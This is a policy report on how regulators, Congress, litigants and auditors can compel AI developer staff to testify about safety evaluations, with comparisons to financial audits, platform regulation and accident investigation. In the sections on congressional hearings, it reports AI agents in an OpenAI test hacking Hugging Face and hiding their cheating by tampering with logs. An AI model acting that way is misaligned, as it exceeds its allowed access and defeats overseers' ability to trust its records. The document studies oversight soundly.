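The FTC, which ordered Facebook's privacy assessments, can investigate business practices that may be unfair or deceptive. It might investigate an AI developer for advertising a safeguard that the developer's own tests had shown to be unreliable. If the FTC has reason to believe that someone has relevant information, it can send them a civil investigative demand (CID), a type of subpoena that can require documents, written answers or oral testimony. The demand must state what conduct the FTC is investigating and which law may apply.

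The FTC can send a CID to a named individual. If it sends the company a CID with a list of topics instead, the company chooses who testifies, and may not choose the engineer who ran the test. An FTC investigator questions the witness under oath in a private hearing, and a stenographer records the answers. Apart from the witness's lawyer, the law excludes almost everyone else, so an engineer would not have to answer in front of a manager.

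A recipient who objects must first discuss the problem with FTC staff, and can then petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. The petition is due within 20 days, or by the compliance deadline if that is sooner, and FTC rules give the commissioners 40 days to decide. A witness can therefore delay testifying for about two months before the FTC goes to court, where the dispute could last much longer.

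The FTC can also require written reports and answers to specific questions under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. In September 2025, it sent such orders to seven chatbot companies, asking how they measured, tested and monitored harm to children and teenagers. The FTC can use these orders for broad studies without a specific enforcement action (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*), but companies must still answer them. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* reports that nine companies that received orders in October 2026 had 45 days to answer. Because the company writes the answers, a 6(b) order is much closer to an information request under the EU's AI Act than to an interview.

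### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

The FTC's autumn 2026 inquiry uses civil investigative demands (CIDs) and reaches individuals. On September 30, a senior official said the agency planned to compel testimony from executives at leading AI organizations, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that on October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

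The FTC followed on October 26 with demands that Anthropic executives testify. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands and said individuals at other AI companies had received similar ones. The agency did not name anyone. *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (Infobae, 2026) reported on November 4 that the FTC had set no public date for the testimony and announced no formal action against either company.

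These reports mention executives but not engineers, so it isn't clear that the FTC has tried to question the people who run evaluations. Executives could still be useful witnesses. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to its Risk Reports. If either received a demand, investigators could ask which doubts that person had considered before approving a report.

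The FTC's consumer protection mandate limits what it can ask. *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing* (Lima-Strong, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chairman, told senators in April 2026 that it must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator". Investigators could reasonably ask how a cybersecurity test led to a break-in, or whether a public claim about safeguards matched the results. They would find it harder to justify asking whether a biological weapons evaluation gave the model enough attempts, unless the company had made a misleading public claim about the result.

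The official who spoke to Reuters said the FTC planned to question executives from organizations including METR. An auditor can therefore become a witness, and the FTC could demand the auditor's interview notes. Promising an employee anonymity would not normally give the auditor a legal reason to withhold them. Auditors should explain this to staff before an interview and leave unneeded names out of their notes.

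### State attorneys general and the SEC

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection laws and have similar powers. California's can require documents, written answers and testimony during an investigation, and can ask a state court to enforce the demand. OpenAI received at least three state subpoenas in 2026:

- On June 12, New York served one on behalf of 42 states, according to Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Hoodline (2026) reports that it asked for product road maps and material on testing and the safety team.
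- On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced one about the Hugging Face hack.
- Around the end of September, California served one about cybersecurity incidents and risks. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta said that developers are responsible for preventing attacks during testing as well as after release.

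Public descriptions of these subpoenas mention documents and questions for the company, but not testimony from a particular employee. OpenAI said it looked forward to giving California information about the incident, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. If a state wanted an engineer's testimony, California would have an advantage because most of the likely witnesses live there. Alabama would probably need a California court's help to question someone in San Francisco.

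The SEC can compel testimony when it suspects a violation of securities law. Its staff first need a formal order of investigation, which lets them subpoena witnesses and question them under oath. If a witness refuses, the SEC can ask a federal court to order compliance.

Anthropic's planned share sale gives the SEC more statements to check. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that the company's registration statement contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures. If a company told investors that its models had passed a safety evaluation, but its staff knew the test had not run properly, the SEC could question those staff. However, the SEC would have to be investigating something that mattered to investors, and a weak test might endanger the public without misleading a shareholder.

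In February 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was looking into whether OpenAI had misled investors and had subpoenaed the company for internal records. The SEC keeps its investigations confidential, and they can last for years, so an outsider may never learn whom it questioned or what they said.

### Congress

A congressional committee can investigate almost any subject on which Congress might legislate, which would easily include AI safety testing, and it doesn't need to suspect a violation. Committees usually start with a letter or an invitation, and a witness can decline either.

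Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate homeland security subcommittee, wrote to Sam Altman on September 9, 2026, about the Hugging Face hack. His letter contained 16 detailed questions and set an October 1 deadline, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that Hawley said Altman had also declined an invitation to testify at a September 30 hearing.

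If a developer's employee declines to testify, a congressional committee can issue a subpoena. House chairs can often do this alone, while many Senate chairs need the senior minority member's agreement or a committee vote. If the employee still refuses, the full House or Senate can vote to refer them for prosecution for contempt, which carries up to a year in jail. Congress can also ask a court to enforce some subpoenas.

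The threat of a subpoena is often enough to secure testimony. In November 2026, three House committee chairmen asked Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, for a closed-door interview on December 1 about chip exports. They gave him until the evening of November 13 to accept "or a subpoena will be issued" (IANS, *House Republicans threaten former Nvidia chief executive Huang subpoena*, 2026). *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that by the end of November, lawmakers expected the interview to go ahead on schedule.

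Punishing a witness who keeps refusing takes much longer and may not produce an answer. A House committee subpoenaed Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, in September 2021. He never testified to the committee, which had been dissolved by the time he went to prison for contempt in July 2024.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, and their subpoena power, from January 3, 2027. House Democrats wrote to OpenAI in October about its dismissal of three safety researchers, but they were in the minority and could not compel a reply. In the new Congress, a committee chair could ask the same questions under subpoena and call both the researchers and the managers who dismissed them to testify.

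### Depositions in lawsuits

People suing a developer can question its staff in a deposition, where a witness answers a lawyer's questions under oath before trial. In US federal courts, each side can normally take ten depositions of up to seven hours each. The lawyers can choose a specific engineer, or list topics and have the company send someone prepared to answer on its behalf. If a witness refuses to answer, the lawyers can ask the judge to order an answer, and defying that order can lead to penalties or contempt.

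Witnesses at hearings tend to be chief executives, but depositions are a better way to reach the person who ran a test. Courts often protect top executives from questioning if a less senior employee knows the same facts. It would be hard to protect an engineer on those grounds if no one else knew why a team restarted a run.

A lawsuit has to survive long enough to reach depositions before it can compel testimony from a developer's staff. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in federal court in August 2024, claiming it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. His lawyers deposed Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, 14 months later, in October 2025.

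A newer case could lead to questions about an evaluation. Liu reports that on September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, alleging that the company had violated California's computer-access law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The hack happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, so if the case proceeds, the plaintiffs will have good reason to depose the people who designed and monitored that evaluation. They would still have to show that their questions were relevant to the hack, and couldn't use the case to examine all of OpenAI's testing.

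### What AI staff have said about safety testing

The spring 2026 trial in *Musk v. OpenAI* produced some of the clearest sworn evidence on how a developer handled safety reviews. In a recorded deposition played at the trial, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the company's Deployment Safety Board.

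Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it. She did not think the model itself posed a great danger, but she wanted the company to establish strong habits before its models became more powerful.

Journalists had already reported the substance of both episodes. The testimony added named witnesses who spoke under oath and could be questioned by opposing lawyers. OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-4 does not mention the Indian deployment, so its readers would have had no reason to ask about it. Both witnesses described whether OpenAI had followed its review process, and neither settled whether a particular test was any good. OpenAI won the case, although an appeal was expected, according to BitcoinWorld's *State attorneys general launch investigation into OpenAI, subpoena issued by New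 York*. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict did not resolve disputes about safety.

Sutskever's deposition was less useful as evidence on testing. Before OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in 2023, Sutskever had written the directors a memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Under questioning, Sutskever said that much of his material had come from Murati and that he had not checked some of the claims with the other people involved. People under oath have a reason not to lie, but they may know about events only secondhand, so lawyers had to question Murati to get closer to the facts.

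The wrongful-death suits against OpenAI concern testing more directly. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing for its GPT-4o model into one week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI had earlier told The Washington Post that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

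A complaint contains allegations, not testimony, so it can't show which account is right. The suit's defendants include unnamed employees, listed as "John Does", because the family did not know who had taken part in the decisions. A deposition could identify them and establish which tests they had planned, which they ran and who set the deadline. OpenAI's published report on GPT-4o describes the testing but doesn't give these details.

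Staff have also testified voluntarily before Congress. William Saunders, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that the company had pioneered aspects of testing for dangerous capabilities but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". His testimony gave senators a former insider's judgment that no company report would have included, but it did not document a specific flawed test that someone else could check.

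In November 2025, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Dario Amodei to testify about Chinese hackers' use of Claude in a cyberattack. The invited executives could choose whether to appear and had until December 3 to confirm, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who led the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities. He would have been a more useful witness for an auditor than Amodei, but the hearing focused on the attack and wider cybersecurity threats rather than how his team reached its conclusions.

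At Hawley's hearing in September 2026, senators heard about an OpenAI cybersecurity test from an outsider, METR president Chris Painter. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents during the test and that roughly 700 had taken part in compromising Hugging Face. He also said agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, including by interfering with logs. METR had helped to publish a study of the incident a month earlier, so the hearing probably did more to publicize existing evidence than to add new evidence. Because Altman was absent, senators could not ask him why OpenAI had set up the test that way.

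### What an auditor could use

An auditor can suggest questions to an agency or committee, but can't make it ask them or share the answers. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, an IVO could refer violations to prosecutors, who would face much the same delays. The waits in the table are estimates based on the procedures and cases above.

| Who compels the testimony | Likely wait if the witness resists | Who sees the answers first | Can an auditor use them? |
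|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Two months or more before the case reaches court, then probably several more | FTC staff, who can share them with Congress and other law enforcement agencies | Only if the person who testified consents, or the FTC makes the evidence public in a lawsuit |
| State attorney general | Several months, and longer if the witness lives in another state | The attorney general's office and sometimes other states | Usually not unless the state publishes them or uses them in court |
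| SEC | Several months for the testimony, and often years before any public case | SEC staff, who can share them with prosecutors | Usually not before a public case, unless the witness can obtain and share a transcript |
| Congressional committee | Weeks if the threat of a subpoena works, but possibly years if it doesn't | Members and staff, or everyone if the hearing is public | Yes, if the committee publishes them |
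| Party to a civil lawsuit | Often a year or more after the suit begins | The parties, their lawyers and approved experts | Yes, once they become public in court |

An auditor would rarely get testimony through any of these bodies before a model's release. Testimony is more useful for checking an old evaluation, or for learning which questions to ask about the next one. An auditor could see confidential testimony early by working as an expert for one side in a lawsuit. But the court would normally forbid using it outside the case, and the auditor might find it harder to appear independent afterwards.

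Testifying at an FTC hearing does not normally stop a witness from discussing the same events with an auditor. The company would still have to lift its own confidentiality restrictions, and the witness's lawyer might advise against talking to the auditor, because any difference between the two accounts could cause trouble later.

### The engineer's rights and duties

A subpoenaed engineer can bring a lawyer to an FTC or SEC hearing, a deposition or a congressional interview. The company's lawyer may be enough when the company and the engineer have the same interests, but not if the engineer's best defense is that a manager ordered a shortcut.

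The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution also lets the engineer refuse to answer if a truthful answer could help convict them of a crime. This protection applies in civil lawsuits, agency hearings and Congress, but it does not cover answers that would only embarrass the engineer or get them fired. Most evaluation work carries little criminal risk, but the concern is reasonable when test agents have broken into other companies' systems. Florida opened a criminal inquiry in April 2026 over a mass shooting whose suspect had allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it, according to *OpenAI Faces Multistate Regulatory Probe and Florida Lawsuit*.

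If someone refuses to answer in a civil case, the judge or jury may be allowed to infer that the answer would have been unfavorable, though a defendant's silence in a criminal trial can't be held against them. The authorities can also get a court order that forbids prosecutors from using the testimony against the witness, who then has to answer. Companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege, so an engineer who keeps the company's test logs can't withhold them on the ground that they are incriminating.

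A confidentiality agreement doesn't normally defeat a subpoena, because a private contract can't cancel a legal duty to give evidence. Many agreements allow disclosures that the law requires, often on condition that the employee warns the company first. The company can then object or ask the court for a protective order, which limits who may see the testimony and how they may use it. In a lawsuit, for example, a judge could let the other side's lawyers and experts hear about a model's architecture but keep the details from a competitor. Legal privilege still applies in court, but congressional committees don't always consider themselves bound by it.

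The subpoena covers only what the questioner asks for. An engineer who volunteers unrelated secrets, or repeats their testimony to a journalist, may still breach their confidentiality agreement. Former staff who agree to speak to Congress without a subpoena face a similar risk, because the company could argue that they weren't required to disclose anything. A committee can reduce this risk by issuing a "friendly subpoena" to a willing witness.

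## How do other industries make people answer auditors and inspectors?

UK law gives private financial auditors a legal right to answers from individual employees, and people who mislead them risk prison. In other industries, the duty to answer often falls on the company, or only a public body can make an individual answer. These systems weren't designed for AI, and some have worked less well in practice than their rules suggest.

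### Financial auditors in the UK

The *Companies Act 2006, Section 499* lets the firm that audits a company's annual accounts require "any officer or employee" to give it the information or explanations it thinks necessary. Former staff must also answer questions about the time they worked there. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the UK law largely lets the auditor decide what is necessary.

Until 2004, auditors could demand explanations only from a company's officers. Parliament then let them demand explanations from employees too, in a provision headed *Auditors' rights to information*. An auditor can therefore question the clerk who made an entry as well as the finance director who approved it.

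Section 501 of the *Companies Act 2006* (2006) sets a much heavier penalty for misleading an auditor than for staying silent. A person who knowingly or recklessly gives a materially misleading answer faces up to two years in prison. Someone who fails to answer promptly faces a fine of up to £1,000, unless answering promptly was not reasonably practicable. The auditor can also ask a court for an injunction, and anyone who defies it risks being held in contempt. An auditor that still can't get the information it needs must say so in its report, according to the Act's official notes.

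The word "recklessly" would matter in an AI audit. Suppose an engineer tells the auditor that every cybersecurity task ran with the best scaffolding, knowing that nobody has checked and that the claim may be untrue. Under a similar law, the engineer could be guilty even without intending to deceive anyone.

The UK offence has a poor record, however. The camera maker Olympus hid losses for 13 years in a $1.7 billion fraud, which came to light in 2011. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud, charged Olympus and its UK subsidiary Gyrus with misleading Gyrus's auditor. The courts ruled that a company under audit cannot commit the offence, because it is not among those listed in section 499, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Business crime* (2016) explains. The SFO dropped the case in November 2015. It could not prosecute individuals either, because Japan does not extradite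 its nationals, according to the SFO's *Gyrus Group Ltd and Olympus Corporation* (2015).

The list also leaves out a parent company and its staff. For example, section 499 would not normally oblige an engineer at Google in California to give an explanation to the auditor of Google DeepMind's UK business.

ICAEW's *Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors*, a 2021 opinion piece on the accountancy body's website, criticizes the lack of successful cases and calls the penalties "woefully inadequate". Prosecutors may also prefer broader fraud charges. Accounting Today's *Four people charged with fraud over the Patisserie Valerie accounting* reports that three men connected to the bakery chain Patisserie Valerie are charged with making false representations to its auditor and two banks. They deny the charges. The SFO's *Patisserie Holdings PLC* (2024) shows that the investigation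 began in October 2018 and the trial should start in January 2028.

A trial nine years later comes too late for an auditor who needs an answer before a model's release. The threat of a trial may still make people more careful in interviews, but prosecution records can't show how often.

### Limits on using the answers

A person who must answer an auditor may have to admit to a crime. Section 499 therefore stops prosecutors from using the answer as evidence against that person, except in a prosecution for misleading the auditor. It also lets people withhold legally privileged information.

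In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights explained why such limits are necessary. Government inspectors had compelled Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, to answer questions about a takeover. Prosecutors later used his answers at his criminal trial. The court ruled that this use of his answers violated his right not to incriminate himself.

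The limit in section 499 seems narrower than the "get out of jail free card" the ICAEW piece calls it. An employee who lies to the auditor can still go to prison for the lie. If an employee truthfully admits to falsifying an invoice, prosecutors can't use the admission to prove the fraud, but section 499 does not stop them from using the invoice itself.

The limit applies only to criminal proceedings, so the company could still use the answer in a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing. The same protection would give an AI engineer no extra defense against dismissal, which is probably a more realistic fear than prosecution.

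### Financial auditors in the US

US law concentrates on stopping people from deceiving auditors. SEC Rule 13b2-2 forbids directors and officers of public companies to make materially false or misleading statements to auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led the SEC to extend the rule, which now also forbids officers, directors and anyone acting under their direction to coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence an auditor if they knew, or should have known, that this could make the company's accounts materially misleading.

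The rule does not oblige anyone to answer an auditor. It would cover a clerk who gave the auditor a false invoice on the finance director's orders, but might not cover one who did so on their own initiative. The SEC can seek civil penalties, and a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

The ICAEW piece contrasts the UK's record with the SEC's enforcement, which it describes as active and successful. Criminal cases can still fail. In 2010, a federal appeals court overturned the convictions of Prabhat Goyal, the former chief financial officer of the software company Network Associates, including those for lying to its auditors. The court found insufficient evidence that he had knowingly deceived them. Prosecutors could find it even harder to prove that someone lied about whether an AI evaluation was thorough enough.

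US auditors have a quicker way to put pressure on a company. Before giving an opinion, they must obtain written representations from the managers responsible for its finances and operations, normally including the chief executive and chief financial officer. The managers confirm, among other things, that they have provided all relevant records and disclosed any fraud they know about. If they refuse to sign, the auditor can't give a clean opinion and will usually withdraw or decline to give any opinion. A listed company needs audited accounts, so it can't easily ignore this.

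The assurance checklists METR used with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 served a similar purpose, but did not require executives to sign the answers by name. They were more specific than the standard UK representation letter, which is too vague to support enforcement, according to the ICAEW piece. For example, a statement that training put no direct pressure on a model's chain of thought is much easier to disprove than a statement that the company has provided all relevant information.

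The PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of US public companies, can investigate when an audit goes wrong. When a firm registers with the PCAOB, it must agree to comply with requests for testimony, and it must get similar agreements from its staff, according to the statute on govinfo. A firm or accountant who refuses to testify can lose the right to audit public companies. Even so, an accountant named Farhang withdrew his agreement to testify after his former supervisor testified, according to a PCAOB legal brief.

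The PCAOB has wide powers over auditors, but it cannot itself force employees of the companies they audit to answer questions. The PCAOB's *Statement on Subpoena Requests in Disciplinary Proceedings* acknowledges that these employees may be unwilling to give their account voluntarily. Under Justia's *Sec. 7215*, the PCAOB can ask the SEC to subpoena them, and the SEC decides whether to do so.

### Auditors and regulators of online platforms

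The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Zornetta (2026) treats these audits as part of a wider set of transparency duties. The audits assess how platforms handle risks such as illegal content and harm to children, and review the companies' own risk assessments. They are therefore a fairly close parallel to an audit of AI safety evaluations.

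Article 37, in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022), requires platforms to help their auditors by "answering oral or written questions" and forbids them to hamper or unduly influence the audit. The duty falls on the company, which could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The article does not require individual engineers to answer an auditor's questions.

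The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) fills part of the gap with more detailed rules. It requires platforms to give auditors access to personnel, including those of relevant subcontractors. Its preamble suggests interviews with engineers, data scientists, software architects and compliance officers, and says the company may need to provide secure facilities. The preamble also says companies should not use contracts to influence how auditors choose their procedures or collect evidence. OpenAI's right to choose which employees Apollo Research can interview would be hard to reconcile with that limit.

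A platform's audit report must include the platform's contract with its auditor as an annex. If the auditor could not examine something, the report must include an explanation. Readers can learn more about the terms of a platform audit than about those of most AI evaluations, whose contracts remain private.

The Commission, which enforces the act, can interview individuals only if they agree, but during an inspection of a company's premises its officials can question any member of staff. If an employee gives a misleading answer and the company fails to correct it, the company can be fined up to 1% of its turnover. The employee does not face that fine, but the company has good reason to make sure the employee's answers are accurate.

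The Commission imposed the act's first fine, of €120 million, on the social network X in December 2025. The fine concerned misleading account verification, X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not a refusal to answer an auditor. It is unclear how the act's fines affect auditors' interviews.

Once Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has opened an investigation into an online service, section 106 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets it order current and former officers and employees to attend an interview and answer questions. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is a crime, as is knowingly or recklessly giving a materially false answer.

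Both offences carry only a fine, so an engineer who lied in an interview would not risk prison for that offence. The penalty for some written answers is heavier. Ofcom can make a company name a senior manager who is responsible for its response, and that manager faces up to two years in prison if the company knowingly gives false information and the manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

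Prosecutors can use an interviewee's answer only in limited circumstances, such as in a case about whether the answer was false, or when the interviewee contradicts it while testifying in another criminal case and their side raises the earlier answer. Legal privilege still applies.

According to Ofcom's *Online safety information gathering guidance*, the regulator may order an interview when first-hand accounts would help or few records exist. Ofcom typically gives at least seven days' notice and lets the interviewee bring a legal adviser, but does not pay for one. If the interviewee is a current employee, Ofcom must inform the employer by sending it a copy of the notice.

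Ofcom can order people outside the UK to attend interviews, but might struggle to punish someone in San Francisco who ignored the order. By February 26, 2026, it had sent 197 written information notices to businesses with US addresses, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026). The request did not cover interviews, so the reply does not show how often Ofcom has compelled one.

The act also lets Ofcom appoint an outside expert, called a skilled person, to report on a company at the company's expense, an arrangement between a private audit and a government investigation. Anyone who works or used to work for the company must give any help the expert reasonably requires. The company may sometimes choose the expert, but only with Ofcom's approval. Ofcom's control over the appointment removes much of the doubt about independence that arises when an auditor relies on the company to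 invite it back. The weak point is enforcement, because the criminal offences for refusing or lying in an Ofcom interview do not cover someone who refuses to help a skilled person.

### Accident investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents, but does not regulate or punish the companies involved. It can subpoena witnesses and documents, put people under oath and ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena. An interviewee can bring one representative of their choice, who may be a lawyer.

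Federal law bars people from using any part of the NTSB's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. This makes it somewhat easier for companies and witnesses to help investigators find out what went wrong. The NTSB applies the ban to the board's report on the cause, but lets people use its investigators' factual reports in court. The ban does not give witnesses immunity from prosecution, so they can still invoke the Fifth Amendment.

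Subpoenas and interviews are useful when records are missing, as a recent investigation shows. On January 5, 2024, a panel known as a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug and closed it without refitting four bolts, and investigators could find no record of who had done the work. Two months later, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing had still not supplied the names of the team responsible for doors. Boeing supplied them soon afterwards.

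Homendy then warned that focusing too much on the names of front-line workers could discourage them from talking. The interviews were more useful for explaining how the factory worked than for finding a culprit. Workers described pressure to work too fast and to do jobs they were not qualified for. Only one member of the door team had opened a door plug before, and that person was on vacation when someone opened this one. An AI auditor might learn similar things by asking who normally checks a test configuration and who was available on the day.

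### Staff who certify aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing and other manufacturers set up units of their own employees to do some of the agency's work in certifying that aircraft meet federal safety rules. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the unit members who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which makes it illegal for supervisors at makers of large passenger aircraft to interfere with employees who do certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Interference includes threats, harassment and berating that a reasonable person would think were meant to improperly influence their work. It also includes giving these employees other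 duties that conflict with certification.

The law protects the people whose answers a regulator relies on, but doesn't create a new duty to answer auditors. A supervisor who interferes with them faces a civil penalty. Members must report interference to the company, which must investigate and send the results to the FAA. The FAA also approves each member individually. The 2020 act extended an existing aviation whistleblower law to manufacturers' staff, so they can challenge a dismissal for reporting a safety violation.

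These changes seem to have helped without solving the problem. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the act found that Boeing's reorganization of its unit had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through decisions about salary and which employees to furlough first. In September 2025, the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for violations that included pressing a unit member to approve a 737 MAX after the member had found that it did not meet the standards.

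The staff who run AI safety evaluations are in a similar position, because a company pays them to produce findings that could delay its products. But they do not work on a regulator's behalf, so they lack the protection that comes with that role. The Boeing panel's findings also suggest that banning threats is not enough if the same managers still control pay and promotion.

### Chemical weapons inspectors

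The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors interview any staff at a facility they inspect, but representatives of the inspected country must be present and can object that a question is irrelevant. If the lead inspector insists it is relevant, the inspectors submit the question in writing and the government replies. The inspectors can record a refusal in their report, along with any explanation given.

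The convention puts the duty to cooperate on the government and sets no penalty for an individual who stays silent. The representatives can protect state secrets and stop inspectors from going beyond their mandate, but they do little to protect an employee who wants to reveal something the government would prefer to hide.

Interviews and other checks have not always established what chemical weapons a country has. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began assessing Syria's declaration in 2014. It still could not confirm that the declaration was accurate and complete when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

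Official observers can also make honest answers less believable. UN inspectors faced this problem before the 2003 war in Iraq, which was not then a party to the convention. The Security Council had demanded that Iraq allow private interviews. In January 2003, chief inspector Hans Blix reported that all 11 people the inspectors had asked to interview in Baghdad would speak only at an Iraqi government office or with an Iraqi official present.

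After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Many Iraqi scientists had truthfully denied that any existed, but outsiders had little reason to believe them. An AI developer that insists on having a manager at every interview could damage its credibility in the same way.

### What could transfer to AI

The table compares what each system demands of people and how it protects them.

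| System | Who must answer | Main penalty | Main protection for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK financial audit | Current and former officers and employees | Up to two years in prison for misleading the auditor, or a small fine for not answering | Limits on using answers in criminal cases, and legal privilege |
| US financial audit | Nobody at the company, but officers and people acting for them must not mislead the auditor | Civil penalties, or up to 20 years in prison for a willful violation | Whistleblower law |
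| EU platform audit | The company | A fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | None specifically for interviewees |
| Ofcom interview | Current and former officers and employees | A fine | Limits on using answers in criminal cases, legal privilege and a legal adviser |
| NTSB investigation | Anyone the NTSB subpoenas | Contempt for defying a court order | A representative, the Fifth Amendment and a ban on using the board's report in damages suits |
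| US aircraft certification | No new duty to answer, but supervisors must not interfere | A civil penalty for the supervisor | A reporting channel and whistleblower law |
| Chemical weapons inspection | The inspected country | A note of the refusal in the inspection report | Few, since the observers represent the government |

An AI developer and its auditor could adopt several of these features by contract. Named executives could sign a list of specific statements, and the auditor could refuse to reach a favorable conclusion without their signatures. The auditor could publish the contract with its report, as EU platform auditors must, and list any question the company did not let staff answer. Employees could bring their own representative to interviews. None of this requires a new agency. However, the signatures would matter less than in finance until investors, customers or regulators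 expect an AI company to have a favorable audit.

A personal duty to answer auditors requires a statute. The UK's section 499 is a useful template because it is short and covers ordinary employees, but legislators should learn from the Olympus case and make the company liable too. The law should also cover staff at parent companies, since the people who tested a model may not work for the business that sells it.

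A US version of the UK limit on using compelled answers would need to be stronger. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government can override the Fifth Amendment privilege only if it promises not to use the testimony or any evidence derived from it. Suppose an engineer told an auditor where to find a deleted log that proved a crime. Section 499 would not stop British prosecutors from using the log, but American prosecutors would have to show that they had found it independently. A broad power to compel answers could therefore make some crimes harder to prosecute, and Congress might not want private auditors to decide when to take that risk.

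Section 499 also depends on a licensed profession. Only registered auditors can do these audits in the UK, and professional bodies can discipline them for misusing what they learn. AI has no comparable profession yet. If a law gave the same right to anyone who called themselves an AI auditor, a competitor's consultant could try to use it to obtain trade secrets. It might be suitable to give this right to the FRONTIER Act's licensed IVOs, but the Act's yearly compliance auditors would not need a license.

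Other features need a regulator to approve a skilled person, open an Ofcom-style investigation or decide whether to issue a subpoena at an auditor's request. The proposed Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could take on some of these jobs, but Congress would have to add the powers to the bill. A ban on interfering with evaluation staff would also work better if the staff could complain to a regulator, since their own company might be pressuring them.

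Congress could copy the NTSB's rule on lawsuits without creating an investigator, and bar people from using an audit's conclusions as evidence in a claim for damages. That would remove one reason for companies to keep their staff quiet, but it would also take useful evidence away from people a model had harmed, including families like the Raines who allege that OpenAI rushed its testing. Like the NTSB's rule, the law could still let them use the auditor's factual record, such as which tests the company ran and when, but not the auditor's opinion about the cause.

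## Should auditors be able to compel answers?

Suppose an auditor finds that the log of a cybersecurity test stops halfway and resumes with different settings, and the engineer who ran the test declines to explain why. The table lists four positions on what the auditor should be able to do next.

| Position | What the auditor could do |
|---|---|
| Documents and model access are enough | Ask the company for more records, or run the test again |
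| Staff should be available for private, voluntary interviews | Ask a colleague, and publish the fact that the engineer declined |
| Auditors should have a legal right to answers | Insist on an answer, with a penalty if the engineer refuses or lies |
| Only a public authority should compel answers | Refer the question to an agency, which decides whether to make the engineer testify |

Only the second position has prominent advocates in AI. A law could also combine the four, for example by starting with voluntary interviews and involving a public authority only if those prove insufficient.

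### Documents and model access

Nobody seems to have published an argument that AI auditors should never talk to staff. The narrower claim that records and tests are enough for a sound audit is easier to defend, because another person can check a log or repeat a test but can't rerun a private conversation. An auditor who doubts that a team tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities will learn more by retesting the model than by asking the team.

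Some industry practice fits this view. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organizations test early versions of its models before release, using their own methods to assess a particular capability. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 guidance on outside assessments also emphasizes whether a test measures the right skill and whether others can repeat it. A developer could accept this approach and still allow interviews, but would probably treat them as background to the tests.

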